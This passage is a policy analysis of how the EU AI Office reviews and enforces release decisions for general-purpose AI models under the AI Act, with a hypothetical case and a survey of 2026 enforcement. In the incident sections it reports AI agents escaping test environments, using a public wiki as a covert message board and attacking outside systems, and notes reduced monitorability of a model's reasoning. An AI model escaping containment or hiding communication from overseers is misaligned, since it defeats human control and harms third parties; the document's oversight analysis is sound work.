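With the company's own three-point allowance for later improvements, this result reaches 50%, where its tier begins, even with no allowance for weak elicitation. The experts also exceeded 43%, the figure at which the company had said its justification would no longer hold. The company therefore has to repeat its risk assessment and update its Model Report. If it finds the risk unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to act even without an order from the Commission. The Office no longer has to defend its own view of the right margin, because the company's criteria now lead to the same conclusion.

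Many companies would probably give in at this stage. Suppose this one instead claims the experts' tools were unrealistic and changes nothing.

### Commitments and the threshold for measures

The Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the company before requesting information, access or a measure, but it is never obliged to. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, a company can use the dialogue to offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The company avoids further action for now and helps design its own safeguards, while the Commission gets a faster result than from a contested case.

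The dialogue in the example begins on 24 August. On 14 September the company offers to monitor its users more closely, but it refuses to check the identity of people who use the model's advanced hacking abilities. The Commission considers this insufficient and turns to its power to request measures.

Article 93(1) gives the Commission three options. Under point (a), it may request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which set duties for general-purpose models as a whole. Point (a) does not cover Article 55, which deals with systemic risk. The Commission could use point (a) if the company's technical documentation left out test results, but not simply because it disagreed with the company's risk judgement.

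Under point (b), which covers this dispute, the Commission may request safeguards if an evaluation under Article 92 "has given rise to serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". The Act does not define the phrase, but the concern must come from an evaluation, so a worrying passage in a Model Report or a newspaper article is not enough. It must also relate to a systemic risk, so a fault that affects only a few customers would not qualify.

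"Substantiated" presumably means that the Commission needs evidence others can check, such as the experts' test records. "Serious" could refer to the possible harm, its probability or both. If the experts found a small chance of a catastrophic attack, the company could argue that the concern was not serious because the attack was unlikely, and the Commission could reply that the harm would be severe enough to make the concern serious anyway. A concern does not require proof that harm will follow, and the Commission does not have to show that the company broke any rule.

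Point (b) is therefore useful when the Office considers a company's criteria too lax. The Office would have trouble proving that a tier beginning at 80% infringes the Act. But if its evaluation shows that a model just below that tier can attack a power grid, the Office can request safeguards without settling whether the Framework was lawful. The company may leave its criteria unchanged, but it cannot rely on them to refuse the request.

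Point (c) allows the Commission to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is the most drastic option, yet it has no threshold of its own. Read literally, it lets the Commission request a withdrawal without evaluating the model, as long as the withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect stronger evidence for a withdrawal than for a new filter, because the general requirement of necessity means the Commission must explain why a milder measure would not work.

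### The measure, and a faster route

Article 94 of the AI Act (text published by Mishcon de Reya) also gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before taking it. In the example, the Commission announces its plans on 21 September and gives the company until 5 October to respond.

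On 12 October, the AI Office requests identity checks for access to the model's advanced hacking abilities under point (b). Under point (c), it asks the company to limit those abilities to vetted customers until the checks are ready. The public can still use the rest of the model. By 12 October, the company has sold the model without these safeguards for more than seven months.

The Commission can move faster in an emergency. Suppose that criminals had begun using the model in April to prepare attacks on hospitals. Under Article 5(3) of its procedural rules, the Commission may order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. This requires urgency, a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to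 a breach. The Commission does not need an evaluation, and because of the urgency it can hear the company after ordering the measures.

Interim measures can in principle prevent a release, but the AI Office would struggle to find evidence of a breach in time, because it may see the company's criteria only a week before release and the reasons for proceeding only on the day of release.

The power also has two legal weaknesses. First, the Commission created it in an implementing regulation, citing provisions of the Act that authorise it to arrange evaluations and to set procedures and safeguards for fines. Neither provision mentions a ban on selling a model, so a company could argue that the Commission exceeded its authority. Second, Article 101 does not list ignoring an interim order as grounds for a fine, so the Commission would have to fine the company for the underlying infringement or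 follow up with a request under Article 93.

CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, called for "significant improvements" to the draft rules in its response, *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* welcomed the draft for helping the EU scrutinise models and hold providers accountable.

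### The fine

The company introduces the restrictions, which removes one possible ground for a fine. If it had refused, the Commission could have fined it for ignoring a requested measure but could not have imposed the daily penalty payments that the amending act provides for AI systems such as chatbots. The new powers to inspect business premises also apply only to AI systems.

The Commission still wants to punish the company for the months before October. It opens proceedings and sends its preliminary findings in January 2028, alleging that the company tested the model poorly and therefore did not properly assess the risk. The Commission must give the company at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, excluding supporting annexes, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

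The company now receives the documents cited in the findings, with other firms' business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the documents in the file without redactions, on condition that they do not share them with the company. If the Commission bases its case on a comparison with other signatories' Frameworks, these experts could check the comparison without revealing a competitor's thresholds to the company. The Commission does not disclose its internal documents.

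The Commission must prove the breach and show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Here it has fairly good evidence of negligence, because the company allowed for a gain of only three points although it knew that each of its previous models had gained six. The case would be much weaker if the company had no earlier models and had chosen three points on the advice of external evaluators.

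The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of EUR 2 billion faces at most EUR 60 million. Below a turnover of EUR 500 million, the maximum is EUR 15 million, which is a much larger share of turnover for small firms. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be proportionate.

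A company gains little by delaying. The Commission has five years from the end of a continuing infringement to impose a fine. Each information request, access request or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. The list of actions that restart it does not include informal phone calls.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it issues a decision closing the proceedings. It can reopen them if that decision relied on incomplete or misleading information, if the company breaks its binding commitments, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. Reopening is especially important when a company breaks its commitments because Article 101, unlike the new rules for AI systems, does not list this as a separate ground for a fine.

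### Court review

Under the EU treaties, the company has two months to challenge a Commission decision in court. A challenge does not suspend the decision, so the October restrictions remain in force unless the court orders otherwise. To get its model back on sale before the judgment, the company must persuade the judges that waiting would cause it serious and irreparable harm.

The court has more power over the fine than over the restrictions. It has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount of the fine and may cancel, reduce or increase it on appeal. For the restrictions, it mainly checks whether the Commission had the power to act, followed the procedure, got the facts right and gave sound reasons. In technically complex cases, EU judges usually leave the authority some discretion. The company would therefore do better to show that the experts used tools no customer had than to argue that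 it would have weighed the same results differently.

In a plausible outcome, the judges uphold the finding that the company's tests were inadequate, because Article 55(1)(a) gives them a standard for judging the tests. They reject the Commission's claim that the law required a 14-point margin, because neither the Act nor the Code sets one, and they reduce the fine. The company keeps the identity checks, since the experts' result justified them regardless of the right margin.

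### What a signature changes

The Office has the same powers over companies that have not signed the Code. But a non-signatory has no duty under the Code to send the Office a Framework or a Model Report, so the Office would probably have had to start with an information request, without first seeing the figures that raised its doubts in March. It could not accuse the company of breaking a Framework the company never promised to follow, so it would apply Article 55 directly, with the Code as a benchmark.

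The burden of proof also differs. A non-signatory has to demonstrate other adequate means of compliance, while a signatory that follows the Code can point to its Framework and test results, leaving the Commission to explain why they are not enough. If a non-signatory fails to demonstrate compliance, the Commission could argue that this failure alone infringes the Act, even if nobody can show that the company's model is dangerous. The company would reply that an authority must prove an infringement before punishing it. That argument is strong against a large fine but weaker against a request for more evidence.

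A signatory can probably expect a phone call before a formal request, as in the example, because the Commission focuses its monitoring of signatories on whether they follow the Code and speaks of greater trust in them. But the signatory has no right to such a call.

When the Commission sets a fine, Article 101 requires it to take into account the commitments a company made under a code, but does not specify whether they should lower or raise the amount. A company that followed the Code in good faith and made one mistake can reasonably expect a lower fine. But the Commission could hold the same commitments against a company that ignored them, because the company's own Framework shows that it knew what it was supposed to do. A non-signatory that keeps no written criteria leaves no such evidence, but it also has little to show that it complied.

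## How has the AI Office used its review so far?

By early December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office had publicly used only its power to request information. It had questioned more than 30 companies, then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' attacks on outside systems. The Commission had not announced any model evaluations, formal proceedings or fines. There is no public case in which the Office contested a company's decision to release a model.

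### Informal contact before August 2026

In the first year after the duties took effect, the Office relied on informal contact. Mätzler describes its approach as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He is a lawyer whose company represents model providers, so he saw the contact from their side. Signatories already owed the Office a Framework and, for each new model with systemic risk, a Model Report, but the Office's replies are not public.

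Companies could also refuse to let the Commission examine a model. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that companies would have to answer information requests and, where necessary, give access to models from August 2026. She was answering Piotr Müller, a Polish member, who had asked about the EU's technical capacity after the revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model. By then Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. ENISA supports the Commission's cybersecurity staff but does not supervise model providers under the AI Act.

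### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories and the Office also meet in the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up and the Office chairs. According to the European Commission, the Taskforce is meant to ensure the Code is applied coherently. It is the main place where the Office explains how it interprets individual measures. For instance, the Office gave its position on marginal-risk clauses at the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026.

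At the same meeting, the Office discussed Measure 3.5, which requires a company to keep monitoring a model's risks after release. It explained that a company can analyse how people use the model and feed the results into several steps of its risk assessment. CADE describes this information as a complement to pre-release tests. Digital Magazin reports that the Office published its account of the meeting on 3 August, the day after its enforcement powers began, and concludes that a company can no longer test a model once and consider the matter closed. The Code already ruled that out, but the Office reportedly said only that companies "can" analyse usage, which does not clearly make this method a duty.

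Usage data could still change a release decision. Suppose the invented developer accepted the model's cyber risk on the assumption that customers would rarely connect the model to professional hacking tools. If its records show after two months that many do, that assumption no longer holds, and the developer has to assess the risk again. A developer that publishes its model's parameters cannot collect such records from people who run the model on their own computers, so it has to rely on weaker evidence, such as incident reports and outside research.

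The Taskforce is better suited to general questions than to a dispute over one release. Competitors attend the same meetings, so a company is unlikely to discuss its unpublished thresholds there.

### The requests of August 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that a Commission spokesman had confirmed requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, about both safety and model training. Mondaq's date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published on the weekend of 29 August, which AFP quoted in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*.

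In October, Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received requests about safety and about 20 companies had received requests about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

| | Safety and security | Copyright and transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | About ten companies with the most advanced models | About 20 companies |
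| Subjects | Protection against theft of the model, by people or by other AI systems; test environments that a model cannot leave; access for external evaluators and the company's response to their recommendations; monitoring after release | Compliance with EU copyright rules; summaries of the training data |

Mondaq counts more than 30 recipients for the copyright questions alone, which does not fit Virkkunen's figures. The number more likely covers both groups.

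For weeks it was unclear who had received the safety questions. In mid-September, Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, cited a report that the Office had mainly written to companies with which it had no informal contact, and noted that the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Mondaq applies the criterion of no informal contact only to the copyright questions, which would explain the confusion. Virkkunen then confirmed in an interview that the Office had written to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic received formal requests even though they had signed the Code. The other names are not public, so it is unclear how many of the ten recipients have signed.

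The letters' legal form also caused confusion, because the Office titled them "Simple request for information". The title did not make an answer optional. Article 91, which governs models, does not distinguish between simple requests and binding decisions, and a provider that ignores a request under it risks a fine. In some other areas of EU law, however, the Commission can choose between a binding decision and a simple request, which a company may leave unanswered. Mondaq describes this choice for AI systems under the Office's supervision. Virkkunen said in November that every company had replied, so the question did not arise in practice.

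The Office asks signatories for some information that should be in their Model Reports anyway. One advantage of a formal request is that the Commission can fine a signatory for a misleading answer, whereas a misleading statement in a Model Report breaks a voluntary commitment, and the Commission would have to show that it also infringed the Act before imposing a fine. The Office can also compare the answers with the reports it already has.

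The AI Office's publicly known questions concern the evidence and safeguards behind a release decision, not the decision itself. Public accounts include no question about where a company's risk tiers begin or how it set its safety margin. The AI Office may have asked such questions, since Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on their duties under Article 55, which include assessing and mitigating risk.

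The Office also sent guidance on how outsiders should evaluate a model. Virkkunen explained to TVN24 and other media that the models have become so advanced that evaluating them takes great expertise and enough time. If the companies received the guidance on 24 August, OpenAI had ten days before it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, too few to organise new tests that should normally last 20 business days. Anthropic had about four weeks before it released Claude Opus 5.5.

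### The Commission's response to the incidents

The Commission at first said little about the escapes from test environments. On 1 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic and took the matter very seriously, but he gave no details of the discussions, Boursorama reported.

More incidents soon became public. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when the Commission had received it. The date matters because providers must report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's managers had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks. According to Cornelißen, Regnier added that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and that companies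 have to be precise about the measures they plan.

On 11 September researchers described an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out in May on RubyGems, a platform where programmers share software. A journalist asked Regnier that day whether the AI Act let the Commission respond. He said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

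Regnier was describing a power that the Act already gives the Commission, and he did not say the Commission would use it. Cornelißen considers it new that the Commission publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents, though he thinks a recall is unlikely. A recall would also be poorly suited to these incidents, because the agents caused harm while the companies were testing them, and taking a product away from customers does not make a laboratory more secure. It would make more sense if tests showed that the version on sale behaved the same way.

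The Commission has not said whether that is the case, or even which versions of the models are available in the EU. It did have some access to outside evidence, because ENISA was testing both Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5 by 10 September, a week after Astra's release began. As far as is known, these tests were not an evaluation under Article 92, so the Commission could not rely on them alone to demand new safeguards.

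In October Virkkunen commented more directly on release decisions, saying in an interview published by Inside IT that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She also suggested that such statements might be marketing. The Code is less strict, because safeguards can make a dangerous model acceptable to release, as OpenAI had judged in Astra's case a month earlier. The Commission has not publicly objected to that release, so Virkkunen's remark is better read as a political opinion than as the Office's interpretation of Measure 4.2.

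### Further questions and possible proceedings

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which relayed that report without being able to verify it, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient. "Investigating" is accurate in the everyday sense, but the Commission can request information without opening formal proceedings or suspecting a breach.

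The Office wrote to the two companies again on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in Lisbon that the Office wrote because the Commission still lacked an overall picture, despite the companies' incident reports, and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

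Her explanation points to a weakness in incident reporting. The deadlines start only when a company learns that its model was involved, so a company with poor monitoring learns of fewer incidents and can report them later. The Office therefore tends to know least about the companies that most need supervision, unless it gets the information from someone else.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The sources also dated the questions about the incidents to October. Virkkunen's date of 6 November is more reliable because she gave it herself three days later, although there may have been earlier contact. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was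 assessing the replies.

Any proceedings would have to address Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exemption covers the companies' tests. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but this probably does not help the Commission, because that exception concerns deliberate trials outside the laboratory and the companies had intended to keep their agents inside.

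The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the exemption covered everything that happens in a laboratory, the reference to development would have little effect. The lawyers could answer that the reference still matters for models that the provider continues to develop after release.

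Much may therefore depend on which models caused the incidents, one of the questions asked on 6 November. If a model was already on sale in the EU when it attacked an outside system, the exemption for work before release is much harder to invoke. If it was an unreleased prototype, the lawyers' argument is stronger, and Measure 4.2 would apply to its development only as a voluntary commitment that the Commission could not enforce with a fine.

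In proceedings over the escapes, the Commission could find that a company had failed to secure its tests without finding that it should have kept any model off the market.

### Has the Office contested or delayed a release?

No signatory is publicly known to have changed or delayed a release in the EU after contact with the AI Office. The closest candidate is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld in late September while the Office was examining its answers. But the press reports attribute that decision to OpenAI's internal tests and do not mention the Office. A model's availability in Europe can also change for reasons unrelated to EU supervision. Cornelißen notes that US restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June showed how quickly customers can lose access to a model.

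The lack of public cases is better evidence against highly visible interventions than against less visible ones. If the Commission had ordered a company to withdraw a popular model, customers would have noticed within hours. A restriction on one dangerous ability might attract less attention, because companies often adjust what their models refuse to do. If the Office had persuaded a company by phone to widen its safety margin, probably nobody else would know.

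The Office must keep what companies send it confidential, and the experts on its scientific panel sign confidentiality declarations. Companies may publish what the Office told them, but a company that has corrected a risk assessment has little reason to publicise the mistake. The public summary of its Model Report might not show the change either. Mondaq expects the Office to publicise enforcement measures against specific companies in some cases, but that would not reveal informal corrections.

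The AI Office probably has not stopped many releases without the public knowing. It may receive a developer's reasons for a release only on release day, so to object beforehand it would have to rely on earlier contact with the developer or on tests of a previous model. An intervention after release is more plausible, and the public might then see only an update to the model, without learning who had asked for it.

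### The people who carry out the review

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity, according to the parliamentary answer that Pisonero Hernández reported before the enforcement powers began. Their background suits the current incidents better than it suits biological weapons or manipulation, which need different expertise.

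If all 40 people in the safety unit worked only on the ten or so companies that received the safety questions, each company would have about four people to read its Framework, its Model Reports and their updates, its incident reports and its answers to formal requests. The company can assign far more people to writing them. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain found the Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That number is not directly comparable with the 40, because supervision also includes copyright and documentation.

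The Office can also draw on the Act's scientific panel. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms, and most work in academia. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss of control, how well people can monitor what models do, and AI systems that improve themselves, according to the Commission. It met in person for the first time on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

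The panel's members have other jobs, so they contribute knowledge more than working hours. The panel's most important power is to issue a qualified alert, which can prompt the Office to evaluate a model, but no alert has become public. The Office also has a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, who supports its testing of models.

Verdict reports that the Office has opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, both with confidentiality protections. The whistleblower tool could be especially useful for reviewing release decisions, because an employee who believes that managers chose a margin to fit the test score can tell the Office, which would have trouble finding this in a Model Report.

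To test models itself, the Office needs evaluators and secure test environments. It has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including a contract for evaluating the safety and security of AI agents, according to the European Commission. In September the Commission was still building its own test environments and discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported. Making them secure will be hard, since agents exceeded their limits even in tests at the UK's AI Security Institute.

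## Is the procedure a gate or self-certification?

In a gate procedure, a company may not release a product until someone else has agreed or a waiting period has passed. In self-certification, the company itself declares that it meets the requirements and can then start selling. By these definitions the Code's procedure is self-certification, because a signatory needs nobody's agreement and does not have to wait for the AI Office to read its report. But signatories also have duties that most self-certifying manufacturers do not, some of which work a little like a gate. To sort these duties out, it helps to ask who writes the standard, who applies it, whether the release has to wait, who bears the burden of proof, and what the consequences of a wrong judgement are.

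### Five tests applied to the Code

The legislators, the Code's drafters and the company each write part of the standard, but most release decisions depend on the company's part, the acceptance criteria in its Framework. The invented developer's model passed because the developer had set its cyber tier to begin at 50% and its margin at eight points.

The company also applies the standard. Independent external evaluators test the model, but they are not required to judge whether the risk is acceptable. If they raise concerns that the company does not share, it can still release the model, as long as it explains in the Model Report how their input affected the decision.

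The release has to wait for the company's own assessment and Framework, but not for an outsider's agreement.

It is less clear who bears the burden of proof. A signatory must send an authority a written justification of why the risk is acceptable, whereas many manufacturers only keep their reasoning on file. But the signatory does not have to convince anyone. If the AI Office finds the justification weak, the model stays on sale while the Office gathers evidence, and the Commission must prove a breach before it can impose a fine. So when the evidence is inconclusive, the signatory's view prevails, at least for some months.

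A company that misjudges a model's risk could be fined up to 3% of its annual turnover, which equals about eleven days of sales. If it expects to earn more than that by releasing the model a month early, it could still profit after paying the maximum fine. Losing access to the EU market would hurt more. But if the courts adopt the milder reading of Article 55, a careful company that misjudges the risk may pay nothing, although the harm to the public would be just as great.

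### Four EU procedures for comparison

EU law contains both gates and self-certification. A company needs a marketing authorisation before it can sell a new medicine. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Commission and may not complete the deal until the Commission clears it (the standstill rule). Under Article 36 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must consult the data protection authority before processing personal data if its own assessment shows that a high risk would remain. Under Annex VI of the AI Act, providers of most high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software, will check their own compliance once the Act's high-risk duties apply.

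| Procedure | Who writes the standard | Who applies it beforehand | Waiting period | If the authority does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing authorisation for medicines | Legislators, with detailed guidance from the European Medicines Agency | The Agency's experts assess, the Commission decides | Up to 210 days of assessment, plus pauses for the company's answers and time for the decision | No sale |
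| Merger standstill | Legislators | The Commission | 25 working days, and 90 more for an in-depth investigation; both can be longer | The merger counts as approved |
| Prior consultation, Article 36 GDPR | Legislators | The organisation, then the authority if a high risk remains | Up to eight weeks, plus six for complex cases | The organisation may start, but the authority can still intervene |
| Internal control, Annex VI AI Act | Legislators and standards bodies | The provider | None | The provider may sell |
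| Safety chapter of the Code | Legislators, independent experts and the company | The company | None for the AI Office's review | The company may release, but the AI Office can still object |

The default outcome matters as much as the length of the wait. A medicines company carries the risk of uncertainty, because it cannot sell its product until it has proved to the authority that the product is safe and effective. In merger control the Commission carries that risk. It must show that the merger would probably harm competition, which the EU's Court of Justice interpreted in 2023 as "more likely than not", and if it misses its deadline the merger goes ahead. Even so, the companies cannot complete the deal while the Commission investigates, and they can be fined up to 10% of turnover if they do.

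Article 36 of the GDPR looks most like the Code, because the organisation's own judgement triggers the procedure. An organisation that considers its safeguards sufficient does not have to consult the data protection authority. The authority therefore sees the cases where an organisation admits to a problem, which are probably not the ones where it has misjudged the risk. The AI Office, by contrast, receives Model Reports only for models whose risk the company found acceptable. This makes it better placed to catch mistakes, but the reports arrive too late to stop a release.

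The Code is stricter than Annex VI in several respects. A provider using Annex VI doesn't need an outside tester or have to send an authority its reasons for releasing the system. The provider registers the system, signs a declaration of conformity, and keeps the evidence in case an authority asks. But it has to meet requirements that the legislators wrote and European standards will spell out, so it has much less freedom to decide what level of performance is good enough.

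### The case for calling it a gate

Papadatos argues in AI Frontiers that companies must decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable "rather than use their discretion around the time of model deployment". If a company has committed in writing to stop at a certain point, its Framework works as a gate even though nobody outside the company operates it. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, a brief for the European think tank interface, describe a similar process in which a company compares the assessed risk with thresholds it has already set, then must explicitly decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or halt development.

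In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers had already pledged to halt development if they could not guarantee safety. Soder and Prović object that these commitments lacked detailed guidance and any means of oversight. Under the Code, an authority, the AI Office, receives the company's reasons for its decisions and can see for the first time how developers of the most advanced models manage risk. A signatory that ignored its own threshold would have to either admit this to the AI Office or hide it.

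The gate is only as firm as the company's criteria, which the company can change as long as it records the change. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that an internal rule can stop a commercially valuable release. However, OpenAI had its own reasons to be cautious after a summer of incidents, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have released the model without the Code.

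External testing also limits the company's freedom. Papadatos says it addresses a long-standing concern about companies "grading their own homework". The evaluators may find abilities that the company's own testers missed, and the company would find it hard to justify ignoring these in a report to the AI Office. But the testing is useful only if the evaluators are competent and have enough time. Christoph (2026) notes in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage* that there are still few qualified evaluators and no agreed method for making their results comparable. According to Al Jadeed's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يهدد بكوارث أمنية كبرى*, Virkkunen told reporters in Dublin that companies did not seem to devote enough time and resources to testing their models.

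The threat of enforcement gives the promise more weight. Soder and Prović count fines and, in extreme cases, removal from the market among the features that distinguish the EU's approach from voluntary schemes. Papadatos is less sure about the fines, because many leading developers spend far more than they earn and might treat a fine as a manageable cost of doing business. He also expected the Code's success to depend on the Commission's political will. At the time, the US government had objected to the Code and 46 chief executives had asked for a two-year pause.

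A threat of this kind can deter a company from releasing a model carelessly, but it does not stop the company from releasing a model it believes to be safe, even if that belief is wrong.

### The case for calling it self-certification

Carey, who studied the drafts of the Code, questions whether the arrangement reduces risk or merely reinforces "self-regulatory governance under the guise of compliance". Because developers have the expertise, they can determine which risks count, and they are likely to prefer those they can measure with technical tests. He notes that the drafts put risks to fundamental rights on a secondary list for potential consideration, while developers had to assess the selected risks in every case. Discrimination is harder to measure than hacking, and the final chapter also leaves fundamental rights off its list of four mandatory risks.

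Carey also objects that the companies helped to write their own obligations. This is only partly fair, since independent experts drafted the text. The more serious problem is that companies write their own acceptance criteria with no other group taking part.

Even when two companies have identical criteria, their staff make choices that affect the result. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so when the model refuses a task in a capability test, the testers cannot tell whether it could have completed the task. OpenAI decided to count refusals as successes.

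The way a developer counts refusals can change which tier its model falls in. Suppose the invented developer's model solves 38 of 100 hacking tasks, refuses 10 and fails the other 52. The developer can report 38% if it counts refusals as failures, 42% if it leaves them out, or 48% if it counts them as successes. After adding the developer's narrow margin of eight points, only the 38% result keeps the model below the 50% tier. Measure 4.1 does not settle which figure to use.

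Martino Lena presents OpenAI's decision as a value judgement about whether overestimating a model is better than underestimating it. OpenAI chose the more cautious option. But better testing would mostly remove the need for this choice, because the company can run the same tasks on a version of the model that does not refuse. The Code already mentions such versions when it describes the access that testing teams need.

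Her other example from the system card is harder to resolve. OpenAI found that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, but released the model anyway. It treated the model's alignment, meaning how well its aims match those of its developers, as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. Signatories must tell the AI Office if a model's reasoning becomes less legible, but the Code sets no point at which a company would have to stop. OpenAI chose its own limit, and better tests would not settle where that limit should be.

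The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, reached a similar conclusion about biological risk in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. It says the existing requirements give providers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate these risks, document them and report them to the AI Office. Companies use different methods, baselines and formats, so the Office has trouble comparing one company with another. This weakens one of the Office's best arguments against a lax Framework, which is that other signatories are stricter.

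Defenders of the Code can answer that discretion is unavoidable while the science is so young, because a regulator would have to make the same choices about refusals and legible reasoning with less knowledge of the model. That is a good reason to let the company judge first, but not a reason to let the release go ahead before anyone else has seen the judgement.

### Self-regulation that an authority enforces

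Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described a model they called enforced self-regulation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Each company writes rules suited to its own business, and a public agency approves them or sends them back for revision. The company's own compliance staff do most of the inspecting, and the agency checks that they do it properly. It is illegal for the company to break its approved rules.

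The Code partly resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's model, because Signatories write their own rules and assign staff to check them. But the AI Office does not approve the Frameworks, and breaking a Framework is not in itself an offence. Ayres and Braithwaite relied on approval to stop companies from writing weak rules, and on making violations an offence to stop them from ignoring strict ones.

They also argued that regulators should begin with persuasion and escalate to sanctions if it fails. The Commission's powers follow that pattern, starting with a phone call and going as far as a recall. The mild steps work best when companies believe the authority would use the severe ones, and the Commission has not yet had to show that it would do so for AI models.

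Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) fits the Code better. Authorities can require a particular technology, such as a chimney filter, or a result, such as a maximum level of pollution. In management-based regulation, they instead require the company to plan by identifying hazards, choosing countermeasures, monitoring them and correcting what goes wrong. Coglianese and Lazer consider this most suitable when companies differ greatly and the authority cannot easily measure the result. Both conditions hold for advanced AI, where nobody can measure, for example, a model's contribution to a future pandemic.

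One of their examples was food safety, where a fish processor identifies the points at which bacteria could grow, sets a limit such as a maximum temperature, and records whether it stays within that limit. The risk tiers in a Framework play much the same role as these limits. But a fish processor with a bad limit will eventually make people ill, and inspectors can then trace the cause and correct the limit. The AI Office cannot learn this way about harms that may happen only once or never. It can learn from near misses and incidents, which is one reason why delays in reporting them are so damaging.

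Some evidence suggests that planning duties can change what companies do. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Lori Bennear (2007) studied US state laws that require factories to plan how to prevent pollution. For up to six years after the laws took effect, factories under them cut their toxic releases more than other factories did. Those factories could often save money by wasting fewer chemicals, whereas an AI company usually loses money by delaying a release. The result may therefore apply better to testing and record-keeping than to the decision to hold back a model.

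Management-based regulation seems the most accurate description of the procedure. It explains why the Code can improve how companies assess risk and still leave them to decide how much risk to accept.

### Requiring developers to convince a regulator

Akash Wasil and colleagues proposed a stricter approach in *Affirmative Safety* (2024), a year before the Commission published the Code. A company that wants to develop or release a high-risk model would have to present evidence that its activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. Siméon Campos, a co-author, later welcomed the safety chapter.

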